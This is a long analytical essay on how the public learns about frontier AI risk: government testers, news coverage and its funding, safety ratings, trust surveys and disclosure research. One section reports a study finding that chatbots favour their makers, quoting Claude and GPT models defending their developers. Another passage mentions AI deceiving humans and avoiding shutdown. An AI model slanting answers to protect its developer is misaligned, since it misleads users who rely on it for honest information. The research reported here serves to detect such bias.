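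The IPCC's method would probably work badly for frontier AI. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, voted against the UN panel's members and could hold up any sentence about those companies. The method would probably also be too slow. At the pace METR reported in November, the length of the software tasks AI can handle grows roughly tenfold in a year, so even an annual report will contain figures that are badly out of date before the next one appears.

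### The case for public bodies

Public bodies still have a better claim to this role than anyone else, mainly because they have powers that others cannot acquire. A legislature can require a developer to hand over evidence that a private evaluator could only request. Government testers can consult weapons experts whose knowledge is secret, so they can better judge whether a model's advice on biology is dangerous or only sounds dangerous. If the testers fail, elected politicians can question them and change their instructions.

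They can also cover the full range of the public's concerns. Unlike the evaluators inside OpenAI, AISI studies how AI affects the people who use it. It has found that over a third of people in the UK have used AI for emotional support or social contact, and it runs experiments on whether people become dependent on AI.

So far, though, governments have used few of these powers to inform anyone. The UK has a better record of publishing but relies on invitations from developers, while the United States has jurisdiction over the developers but keeps its tests secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's consequential outputs on "institutional faith" alone. The same applies to a government's verdict on a model.

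Having several public bodies under different governments offers some protection. After the White House reportedly silenced CAISI, Americans could still read AISI's findings on American models. They can keep doing so as long as American companies choose to let a foreign government test their models.

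## What do journalists, ratings and chatbots add or distort?

Few people will ever read a system card or a government test report. Most get their evidence about frontier risk from a news story, a letter grade or a chatbot's answer. Researchers have measured some of the distortion these sources introduce, but other complaints about them are based only on financial ties.

### Where exaggeration starts

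Exaggeration in science news, which scientists often blame on journalists, may begin in press releases, before journalists write their stories. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases issued in 2011 by 20 leading British universities with the scientific papers behind them and with any news coverage, 668 stories in all. The study counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the paper did.

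| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated when the release did | News stories that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claiming a cause when the study found a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal or cell research to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added some exaggeration of their own, but most of it was already in the text the universities had sent them.

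Exaggerated press releases got little or no extra coverage. Among those with exaggerated advice, 59% led to at least one news story, compared with 52% of the rest. The other two kinds of exaggeration showed the same seven-point gap, and chance could explain all three. Caveats did not appear to reduce coverage either. Among press releases with a caveat about cause and effect, 69% got coverage, compared with 51% of those without, though few releases had one.

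The study compared different press releases, so it cannot show how journalists would have covered the same release without the exaggeration. An exciting result might also lead the press officer and the journalist to exaggerate independently. Press offices can evidently do better. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, reported that universities made fewer overstated causal claims after the earlier research came out.

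If AI news works the same way, a developer's own announcement matters more than the habits of the reporters who cover it. In August, for example, Benzinga could only repeat Anthropic's mild public wording about the speed of its research. An AI reporter who distrusts an announcement often can't check it against the paper, as a health reporter can, because the developer hasn't published the fuller version.

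### How reporters treat AI companies

Reporters used to let the industry set much of the agenda. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 study of the British press in which nearly 60% of articles about AI centred on companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

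Recent American coverage looks warier. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found that three leading US daily newspapers were cautious in tone and paid more attention to everyday uses than to speculation about the future. The tone was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or sellers. Readers can therefore judge a story partly by whether it quotes anyone from outside the company.

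*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Two AI models identified the moral of each story, such as "be careful" or "progress brings rewards". North American stories stressed caution much more than the others did.

That could mean North American reporters are especially worried about AI, or that they are negative about news in general. Piper and Pearman also looked at 4,000 articles that were mainly about other subjects but mentioned AI or matched the search by accident. In North America, about 33% of the AI articles were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. But 41% of the North American articles on other subjects were negative too, so the AI coverage was slightly less negative than the other coverage. After the researchers adjusted for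 this general negativity, the gap in cautionary morals shrank from 15 percentage points to 5.

Most of the gloom about AI in North American newspapers probably reflects how gloomy newspapers are in general. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that US outlets also cover different AI risks depending on their political leaning. Outlets on both the left and the right gave more weight to discrimination and toxic content than those nearer the centre.

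These studies are better evidence about tone and choice of subject than about accuracy, and a gloomy story can be right. Piper and Pearman's sample of articles ends in September 2024, long before this year's hacking incidents and share offerings. Models from OpenAI and Google judged the articles, which is a small concern in a study of news about AI. The best figure for how closely reporters follow company announcements is still from 2018, when much of the news was about new products and hardly any was about catastrophic risk.

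### Who pays the press

Many news organisations now earn money from the companies they report on. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, licensed its articles to OpenAI in a deal reportedly worth more than $250 million, according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026). OpenAI also pays for local reporting. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) lists several such arrangements, including a 2025 deal that funds Axios' own expansion into cities such as Pittsburgh and Kansas City.

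Anthropic went longer without paying news publishers, arguing that copyright law already allowed it to use what its software collected from their sites. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) reported in November that the company had made a deal with the Associated Press. Two unnamed people told Adweek, which 凤凰网 cites, that Claude could show the agency's results, with credit, on the night of the midterm elections. Neither side disclosed the price. The Associated Press already had agreements with Google and OpenAI.

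News of that deal came out on 5 November, the same day the agency reported METR's finding about the pace of Anthropic's research. One story is weak evidence, but the deal evidently did not stop the agency from publishing news the company can't have liked.

Other publishers have a reason to be hostile to AI companies. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build their AI systems, and the Daily News, the Chicago Tribune and others have since joined the litigation. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that in July they asked the judge to penalise OpenAI for allegedly hiding evidence. OpenAI argues that its use of the articles was fair use, and *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it has cited the American government in support. The publishers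 say the case concerns 10.8 million works, and in early November they were still waiting for a ruling. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Canadian publishers are suing Anthropic.

Even a newspaper that isn't suing an AI company competes with chatbots for readers. An effect of any of this on what reporters write is suspected, but not established. Someone could test for it by comparing how outlets that have deals with AI companies and outlets that are suing them covered the same event, such as the release of METR's assessment.

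Charities pay for AI journalism too, and some of them campaign about AI. In autumn 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofits that criticised it. According to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), OpenAI then complained privately that the reporter's pay came from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, and NBC quietly added a disclosure. Tarbell places early-career journalists in newsrooms. One of its funders is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI risk and was one of the groups mentioned in the story.

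Tarbell answered that it keeps a strict firewall between its funding and its fellows' work and never directs coverage. It also said it was "telling" that OpenAI had attacked the reporting without addressing its findings. Coefficient Giving, another of its funders, said it had no part in decisions about coverage. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and The Verge's parent company said the newsrooms' own editors supervise the fellows. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* accepts that the host outlets check fellows' stories like any others, but argues that the money gives those stories an advantage while newsrooms are laying people off.

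Tani thought the fellows had produced real scoops, some of them positive about AI, but suggested that editors think carefully before hosting reporters paid by a group with a point of view. Semafor, where Tani works, had briefly hosted a fellow and published none of their work. Tani also asked an expert on ethics in nonprofit media for an opinion, but the expert declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

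NBC should have disclosed the connection from the start. That would have taken one sentence and given OpenAI less to complain about. The complaint does not seem to have revealed any factual errors in the story. The funding probably affects which subjects reporters cover more than what they conclude, much as companies' money affects which questions researchers study.

Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* says that the publication is a Tarbell project, that it gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, and that its funders do not interfere. Transformer has criticised both Google's late safety report and the British government's limited access to models. Coefficient Giving also has indirect ties to METR, so agreement between Transformer and METR about a risk is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources.

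### How 37 indicators become one letter

A rating saves the public from having to read anything at all. The best-known one for AI safety comes from the Future of Life Institute, the same nonprofit that helps to fund Tarbell. Unlike the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores openness alone, it grades how responsibly companies behave. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies, and the institute produced the grades in these steps:

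1. Staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous abilities to the protection of whistleblowers. Most of it came from public documents.
2. The institute sent each company 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.
3. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter from A+ to F in the areas they knew about. They decided for themselves how much each indicator should count.
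4. The institute turned the letters into numbers, with 4.3 for an A+ and 0 for an F, and averaged them for each area. It then averaged the six areas and turned the result back into a letter.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- | D |
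| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- | F |

No company did well on "existential safety", which means preparation for extreme risks from future systems, such as losing control of them. The experts also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause if their models became too dangerous.

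A voter could learn from this table in a minute that experts find even the best company mediocre. But a single grade hides how much a company's marks vary between areas. Anthropic's C+ combines good marks for openness with a poor mark for its plans to keep future AI under control. Someone who fears a catastrophe might care only about those plans, yet each area counts for a sixth of the total.

Letter grades also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI scored 2.28, just 0.02 below the start of a C+ on the American scale. The institute's table shows this as a fall from the C+ that OpenAI got in the winter, though its text still calls 2.28 a C+. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had given OpenAI 2.10 and a C the summer before, so its score rose over the year but its letter was the same. The scores are not strictly comparable either, because the institute has since added indicators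 and changed some of the experts.

Individual experts' grades are confidential, so the public can't tell whether the experts all gave a company a C or split between A and F. The institute cannot check what companies say about themselves. It acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are true, and calls this a significant limitation. A company that describes its safeguards well could therefore get a higher grade than one that has better safeguards but says little about them.

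Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights. It told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that its customers can build in whatever safety controls they need. That is a fair point about ordinary business use, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hadn't published the safety framework it had promised at the Seoul summit.

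The institute has also long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the experts share its concerns, according to Axios. One of them, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that lobbies for AI regulation. The institute says it chose the panel for its expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Its members may have no financial conflicts, but less worried experts would probably have given higher grades for existential safety, where the marks depend most on how much preparation the grader thinks is enough.

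Some of the indicators favour the institute's side more directly. One records whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could have good reasons to oppose that ban. Neither indicator seems to have affected the grades much, though. Z.ai answered the survey, and its chief executive was the only one of the nine to sign the statement, yet it got the same D for information sharing as Alibaba Cloud and xAI, which did neither.

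The companies' ranking is therefore more trustworthy than their absolute grades. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that its survey is already affecting discussions inside the companies. If so, the choice of indicators matters even to people who never see the grades.

### When the chatbot explains its maker

When someone asks Claude how dangerous Anthropic's models are, the answer comes from Anthropic's own product. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether chatbots favour the companies that built them. They showed 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, asked for a response in 25 different ways, and scored how favourably each answer treated the company in the story. They had registered their plan in advance, so they could not pick the analysis that gave the most striking result.

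The favouritism score runs from -1 to 1. A model scores 0 if it treats its maker like any other company, and 1 if it always defends its maker and always condemns the rest. xAI's models scored 0.15. Finke and Casper found strong evidence of favouritism in models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, and none in those from Google, Meta and Alibaba.

In one of the more extreme answers, Claude Opus 4.7 read about a customer who had waited over a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem, and advised the user not to change anything significant about their relationship with the company. After reading about an OpenAI model that had made up the grades of applicants for medical training, GPT-5.5 wrote, "Don't make this an OpenAI scandal". Most answers were much less blatant, and nobody could detect the bias from a few conversations.

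A Google model helped choose the stories for the test, which is a drawback because the test found no bias in Google's case. The automated search found only two suitable stories about Alibaba, and the researchers added ten by hand, so the test was less likely to detect a small bias in Alibaba's case.

Nobody knows where the favouritism comes from. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules that forbid it or come close to forbidding it. Finke and Casper consider whether developers trained it in deliberately, caused it by accident, or produced models with aims they did not intend. An accident seems plausible, since a developer's training material could easily describe the developer flatteringly. The stories covered many kinds of controversy, so the study doesn't show how well a chatbot would explain its maker's estimate of catastrophic risk. The study does give people a good reason to ask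 a second chatbot from a different company.

Chatbots can also distort a finding without favouring anyone. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models made broader claims than the originals did, even when asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones.

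This is the same error that turned METR's result about certain software tasks into a claim about AI in general. The models Peters and Chin-Yee tested are now well out of date, and today's may be better, but in their study the newer models tended to do worse than the older ones. We therefore can't assume that progress in other abilities has fixed this problem.

A user who wants to check a chatbot's answer may not know where it came from. *AI news audit 2026* (2026), a Canadian study, asked chatbots with web search about 140 specific news articles. All the chatbots repeated enough of the reporting that many people would have little need to read the original. Of the answers, 52% linked to at least one Canadian site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. If a chatbot summarises a story about METR's assessment this way, the user may never learn which newspaper published it, or whether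 that newspaper has a contract with the chatbot's developer.

### How easily a chatbot can change minds

Favouritism in chatbots matters more because they can be very persuasive. Finke and Casper cite research in which AI was more persuasive than humans, including a 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues in which the humans were experts with an incentive to succeed. AI models also don't tire, and they cost less than political canvassers.

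The aim of those systems was to persuade, whereas a chatbot that favours its maker includes an opinion in its answer to some other question. Finke and Casper also cite evidence that a model's views can influence users even when persuasion isn't the aim. Their own experiment scored the models' answers but didn't measure the effect on readers, so it doesn't show how much favouritism changes opinions.

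Hidden bias is less worrying if its effect is small, but even a small shift could decide a close vote if much of the electorate used the same chatbot. Many people also probably have no firm opinion yet about whether a risk that a developer calls "low" is acceptable.

A developer could also try to persuade people without hiding anything, by letting its chatbot make the company's case to anyone who asks whether AI is dangerous. Many people would probably find the case convincing. So far, it is only a fear that a developer would do this on purpose. A user who wants to guard against it can ask the chatbot for the strongest criticism of its maker, then ask a competitor's chatbot the same question.

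## Whom does the public believe, and does disclosing a conflict of interest help?

A chatbot, newspaper or risk report can inform only people who believe it. People in Britain, Germany and the United States believe scientists about AI more than they believe companies, and they believe chief executives about as little as they believe politicians. But many surveys that seem to cover this subject measured something else, such as who people think should make decisions about AI or whether they think chatbots get their facts right.

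### Who tells the truth about AI?

Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) asks the most direct question about whom the public believes. Edelman, a public relations firm, surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of five countries in October 2025. Respondents rated on a nine-point scale how much they trusted various people "to tell you the truth about generative AI". The table gives the percentage who chose one of the top four points.

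| | Brazil | China | Germany | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends and family | 69 | 88 | 60 | 71 | 71 |
| Scientists and technical experts who study AI | 72 | 87 | 55 | 60 | 53 |
| Scientists and technical experts at companies helping to develop AI | 65 | 87 | 47 | 47 | 43 |
| Technology journalists | 55 | 84 | 41 | 40 | 40 |
| Heads of nonprofits | 52 | 80 | 36 | 40 | 38 |
| Chief executives | 54 | 83 | 33 | 32 | 27 |
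| Government regulators | 44 | not asked | 33 | 36 | 25 |

Outside China, company scientists scored 7 to 13 points lower than scientists who study AI. People seem to rate them lower because of their employer, though they may also have pictured different kinds of scientist. Fortune (2024) reported a similar gap (74% against 66%) in an earlier Edelman survey. It also said that companies need scientists to win the public's trust, but may damage those scientists' reputation for independence by working with them.

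Independence isn't enough to be believed either. In all five countries, heads of nonprofits scored lower than the companies' scientists, perhaps because people doubted their expertise. METR is a nonprofit staffed largely by researchers, so whether a journalist calls it a nonprofit or a group of researchers may affect how much people believe it.

Americans trusted friends and family most, although hardly any Americans have friends or relatives who have seen the evidence on frontier AI risk. What friends and family say about it presumably comes from the news, social media or a chatbot, so the account has been retold one more time.

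"The truth about generative AI" covers jobs, schools and much else besides severe risks. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) came closer to the subject by asking 2,000 American adults whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. The most popular answers included AI researchers at universities, international bodies, researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists. One in five people trusted nobody, as did 30% of those most concerned about AI's long-term effects.

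The survey firm also scored people's knowledge of what AI can do. The lowest scorers trusted AI companies' executives and engineers as much as university researchers. This may not show that knowledge makes people warier of companies, because a high score could partly reflect agreement with the Future of Life Institute, the campaigning nonprofit that commissioned the survey. The correct answers included that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid a shutdown.

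### Three other kinds of trust

YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic (2026) in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing an unflattering figure, though the result also fits its proposal for mandatory independent testing.

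People can believe an AI company's warnings without trusting the company to make decisions. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, 74% of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. At least 47% must therefore have been in both groups, distrusting the leaders while sharing a fear that some of them have expressed.

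It is easy to exaggerate the gap between scientists and executives by mixing answers. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that 54% of Americans trust independent scientists to make decisions about AI, whereas only 13% trust the chief executives of AI companies. The first figure combines people who answered "a lot" and "some", but the second includes only "a lot". (Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft were among the sponsors of the gala at which the network presented the survey.)

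In the same survey, heavy AI users were much more likely than adults overall to trust the chief executive of an AI company over their member of Congress on AI regulation. Among all adults, 34% trusted their member of Congress more, 26% trusted the executive more, and 40% weren't sure. Among people who use AI several times a day, 44% trusted the executive more and 34% trusted their member of Congress more.

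Other surveys measure whether people think organisations behave responsibly. The Pew Research Center found that 59% of Americans have little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, and 67% have little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively (reported in The Next Web, 2026). In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), distrust exceeded trust by 14 points for AI companies and by 22 points for news organisations. Edelman's American respondents trusted technology journalists more than chief executives, but the two surveys may not conflict, because Morning Consult asked about using AI responsibly. Someone might dislike the idea of a newspaper using AI to write its articles and still believe its reporting on Anthropic.

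Trust in a company's product is different again, and it depends heavily on the answers that people can choose from:

- YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adult citizens in the spring, and 47% trusted AI "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide accurate information.
- AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) asked 1,036 American adults in the summer, and only 9% were extremely or very confident that information from AI was reliable and factual. Another 49% were not very or not at all confident, which leaves about four in ten in the middle.
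- Government Technology's *Do Americans trust AI more than they trust the government?* describes a survey of 1,501 American adults in November 2025, in which 37% trusted AI searches to provide reliable information, compared with 31% for the US government and 51% for local television.

None of these figures measures whether people will believe a developer's risk report. Someone might trust Claude to plan a holiday and still assume that Anthropic plays down its dangers. Believing the company can also reduce trust in the product. For example, a user who accepts Anthropic's finding that its model answers more often when it may be wrong should check more of the answers.

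### Does it matter who gives the warning?

To find out how much the speaker matters, researchers would need to give people the same warning about AI under different names. Hardly anyone has done this for catastrophic risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) came fairly close by randomly assigning AI experts one of four texts: a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk. Because each writer made a different argument, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the text. AI experts may also react differently from the public.

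*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a cleaner experiment on other policies. People read short arguments written by an AI model, including one that geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) "poses too many risks and should not be considered". Labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. But each message cited two expert sources and quoted an expert, so readers who distrusted AI could still trust the experts. The label also gave no indication that anyone would profit from changing readers' minds.

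Older research suggests that a speaker's apparent self-interest matters more. In an experiment that Walster, Aronson and Abrahams published in 1966, a convicted criminal persuaded few people that the courts should have less power, but was much more persuasive when arguing that they should have more. The second argument went against the criminal's own interest, so listeners had more reason to think it was sincere.

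The same reasoning applies to a developer's warning. How much it should change a listener's mind depends on how much likelier the developer is to give it when the danger is real:

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it is not)

Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous (odds of 0.25), and a 60% chance that the developer would warn people if it were. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the suspicion of marketing can matter.

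| What the listener thinks | Chance of a warning if there is no danger | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings cost the developer sales | 10% | 60% |
| Warnings are good marketing | 50% | 23% |

The listener in the second row has learned almost nothing, even if the warning is sincere. Both opinions are plausible, since talk of danger can help a company raise money but frightens consumers, as Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) points out.

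*Why People Don't Trust AI and What To Do About It* argues that the industry's talk of danger has damaged public trust in AI. But there is little sign that most people dismiss this talk as hype. In a 2025 Pew survey, 21% of Americans thought people were making AI out to be a bigger deal than it is, while 36% thought people were making too little of it.

### The experiment with jars of coins

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest rely on disclosure. The reasoning is that people who know about a conflict can allow for it.

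Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with students and jars of coins:

1. One student, the estimator, saw each jar briefly from a distance and guessed how much money it held. Closer guesses earned the estimator more.
2. A second student, the adviser, examined the jars closely and sent the estimator a suggested value.
3. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. The rest had a conflict of interest, because they earned more when the estimator guessed high.
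4. Some of the estimators whose advisers had a conflict learned about it before they guessed, and their advisers knew this.

The averages, to the nearest dollar, were as follows.

| | Adviser's suggestion | Estimator's guess |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | $16 | $14 |
| Hidden conflict | $20 | $17 |
| Disclosed conflict | $24 | $18 |

Advisers with a hidden conflict exaggerated, and disclosing the conflict made them exaggerate by another $4. Estimators who were told about it were more suspicious and cut the advisers' suggestions by about $6 instead of $3, but the extra $3 did not offset the extra $4. They guessed higher and earned less than estimators who were not told, and their advisers earned more.

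Cain and colleagues give two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers who expect the listener to discount their advice have a strategic reason to exaggerate more. Disclosure can also make them feel morally entitled to exaggerate, since the listener has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested both mechanisms further and found that showing people biased advice next to unbiased advice was a partial remedy, because it helped them correct for the bias. A citizen comparing Anthropic's August report with METR's review might benefit in the same way, although the review came out much later.

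### Later evidence, and how far it applies

Disclosure can also fail in person. Sunita Sah and colleagues reported in 2013 that it could make people trust advice less but feel more pressure to follow it. Rejecting advice from a doctor who has just admitted a financial interest can feel like an accusation. Newspaper readers can reject Anthropic's claims without facing the person who made them, so this problem is probably minor for public accounts of AI risk.

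*Keeping a Clean Reputation* reports further perverse effects of disclosure and cites surveys of doctors and patients about gifts from drug companies. Patients who believe doctors accept such gifts trust doctors less, and doctors consider the gifts less influential than patients do. AI researchers who own shares in their employer may similarly underestimate their own bias.

*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reports mixed laboratory results on disclosure, and some research suggests that feedback, penalties and social norms reduce the harm. Cain and Banker give little weight to many of the positive results, because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain helped run the original experiment and so has some stake in its conclusion, but the criticism seems sound. A safety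 researcher who sincerely believes that a model is safe does not look like a liar, and a reader has little idea how much to correct for that researcher's salary.

Disclosure can also work by changing what advisers do before they give advice. In experiments where advisers could refuse a conflict of interest, more of them did so when they would otherwise have had to disclose it. An evaluator that must publish its funding may likewise turn down a developer's money. This benefits readers even if they never look at the disclosure.

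The timing of a disclosure may also matter. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), people talked to a chatbot that was trying to change their attitudes or beliefs. Some first read a general warning, and in one study another group also learned the chatbot's specific motives. The warning gave people some protection, perhaps partly because they read it before the conversation. News outlets often disclose a deal with OpenAI at the end of the story, after readers have formed an opinion.

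Conflicts of interest over AI risk are harder to correct for than those in the coin experiment. The estimators knew that their advisers wanted a high number, so they at least knew to guess lower. A developer can gain from playing a risk down or up, so disclosing a financial interest does not tell readers which way to adjust. "Anthropic makes money from this model" is less useful than "Anthropic is about to sell shares and must convince investors that it can keep improving its models". Nobody can check an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe the way the experimenters could count the coins, so the public cannot learn from past estimates how far to trust the next one.

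### What happens when people have time to learn

Surveys record opinions that people may have formed in a few seconds. In a deliberative poll, a sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and answers the questionnaire again. A control group answers the questions without taking part, so the organisers can separate the effect of the event from the effect of the news.

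Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll of this kind from October 2025, with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 more from Colorado. They discussed proposals in Colorado's consumer AI law, which covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people. The law does not cover generative AI, so the poll is better evidence about whether citizens can handle a technical subject than about what they would think of frontier risk.

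An earlier deliberative poll considered three government uses of AI: relocating refugees, helping people move from welfare to work, and deciding on parole. Participants learned more about these uses and became more supportive of them. In Bryson Gillette's survey, by contrast, 71% of the people who knew most about AI's abilities opposed developing expert-level AI under current conditions, compared with 45% of those who knew least.

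These results are compatible, because a welfare programme and an AI that can do an expert's job are very different subjects. The survey also compared different people, so it cannot show that learning made anyone more cautious. The knowledge involved differed too, since participants in the poll learned how particular government programmes might use AI, while the survey tested people partly on whether AI can deceive humans. Whoever writes the briefing chooses which facts people must know to count as informed, and could probably move opinion either way using only true statements.

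Organisers usually ask advisers with opposing views to check the briefing, which is a good precaution. The choice of question also matters, and whoever pays often makes it. In 2023 Meta paid for a forum in four countries, which it ran with the Stanford lab, on how AI chatbots should behave towards their users. That is a reasonable question for a company to ask, but it assumes that the company will go on building chatbots. A control group can show that such an event changed people's minds, but not whether the briefing was fair or the organisers asked the right question.

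## Which arrangements make interested parties' evidence more reliable?

Even a citizen with a whole weekend to study AI risk has to rely mostly on what developers choose to reveal. For more than forty years, economists have studied situations in which one side knows something the other has to act on, and the two want different things. Their models are much simpler than a risk report, but they help explain when an interested party's claims are useful evidence. Researchers have also tested some remedies, mostly in other industries.

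### What a claim conveys when nobody can check it

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied what economists now call cheap talk, in which an informed sender can say anything and faces no penalty for lying. In *Module 4*, a set of Duke University lecture slides, Jiang (2025) works through a simple case that is easy to apply to AI.

Suppose a model's safety is a number m between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The developer knows m and citizens don't. Citizens choose a level of trust, y, which they would like to equal m. The developer would like them to trust the model a little more, at m + b, where b is the developer's bias. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from what it wants:

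citizens' loss = (y − m)²

developer's loss = (y − (m + b))²

Suppose a developer wants citizens to believe a number 0.1 higher than the true one (b = 0.1). If citizens believed exact numbers, a developer whose model was at 0.5 would report 0.6. Citizens would learn to subtract 0.1, the developer would add more, and exact numbers would soon be uninformative.

Broad categories can survive, however. Suppose the developer says only "less safe" or "safer", and the line between the two is at a. Citizens who hear "less safe" choose the middle of the lower range, a/2. Those who hear "safer" choose the middle of the upper range, (1 + a)/2. The line holds only if a developer whose model is exactly at a has no preference between the two words, so the trust it wants must lie halfway between the two responses:

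a + 0.1 = ½ × [a/2 + (1 + a)/2]

This gives a = 0.3. Citizens set their trust at 0.15 after "less safe" and 0.65 after "safer". A developer at 0.2 wants trust of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it honestly says "less safe".

By the same reasoning, each category must be wider than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.4 here, so three categories would not fit on the scale. When b reaches 0.25, even two won't fit, and the developer's statements convey no information.

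With a bias of 0.1, hearing "safer" or "less safe" still cuts citizens' average squared error by 63%, from 0.083 to 0.031. Because "safer" covers 70% of the scale and "less safe" only 30%, citizens learn more from an admission of danger than from a reassurance. The reverse would be true for a developer that gains by sounding dangerous. The model assumes that citizens know the size and direction of the bias, and with AI companies they often don't.

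Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" may be about as much as an unchecked statement can convey. A probability range would be clearer but no less biased.

People are somewhat more honest than the theory predicts. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* describes laboratory experiments in which senders conveyed less information as their interests diverged from the receivers', as Crawford and Sobel had predicted, but still conveyed more than the theory implied. Lying also usually has consequences for the liar, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds to the model. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk creates such consequences, provided someone can find out that a statement was misleading.

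### When silence counts as bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed the case in which a company can stay silent but cannot lie, because others can check its evidence. Suppose many companies have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. If citizens assume that a silent company is average, at 50, every company above 50 gains by publishing its score. The remaining silent companies average 25, so every company above 25 then publishes too. This continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain from publishing. Citizens can then assume the worst about any company that stays silent, and no law has to force disclosure.

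The argument holds only if outsiders can check the evidence, publishing it puts little burden on the company, and citizens know that the company has the evidence and notice when it keeps quiet. These conditions often don't hold in frontier AI. For example, METR let companies withdraw unnoticed from its Frontier Risk Report, so nobody could have held a withdrawal against them. By contrast, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, reporters could see that it was missing and ask why.

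### How trade secrets protect bad news

Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed in 1985 that this reasoning fails when silence may have an innocent explanation. In Dye's basic model, a manager may have no news to report. A trade secret has the same effect if it stops a company from publishing good and bad results alike.

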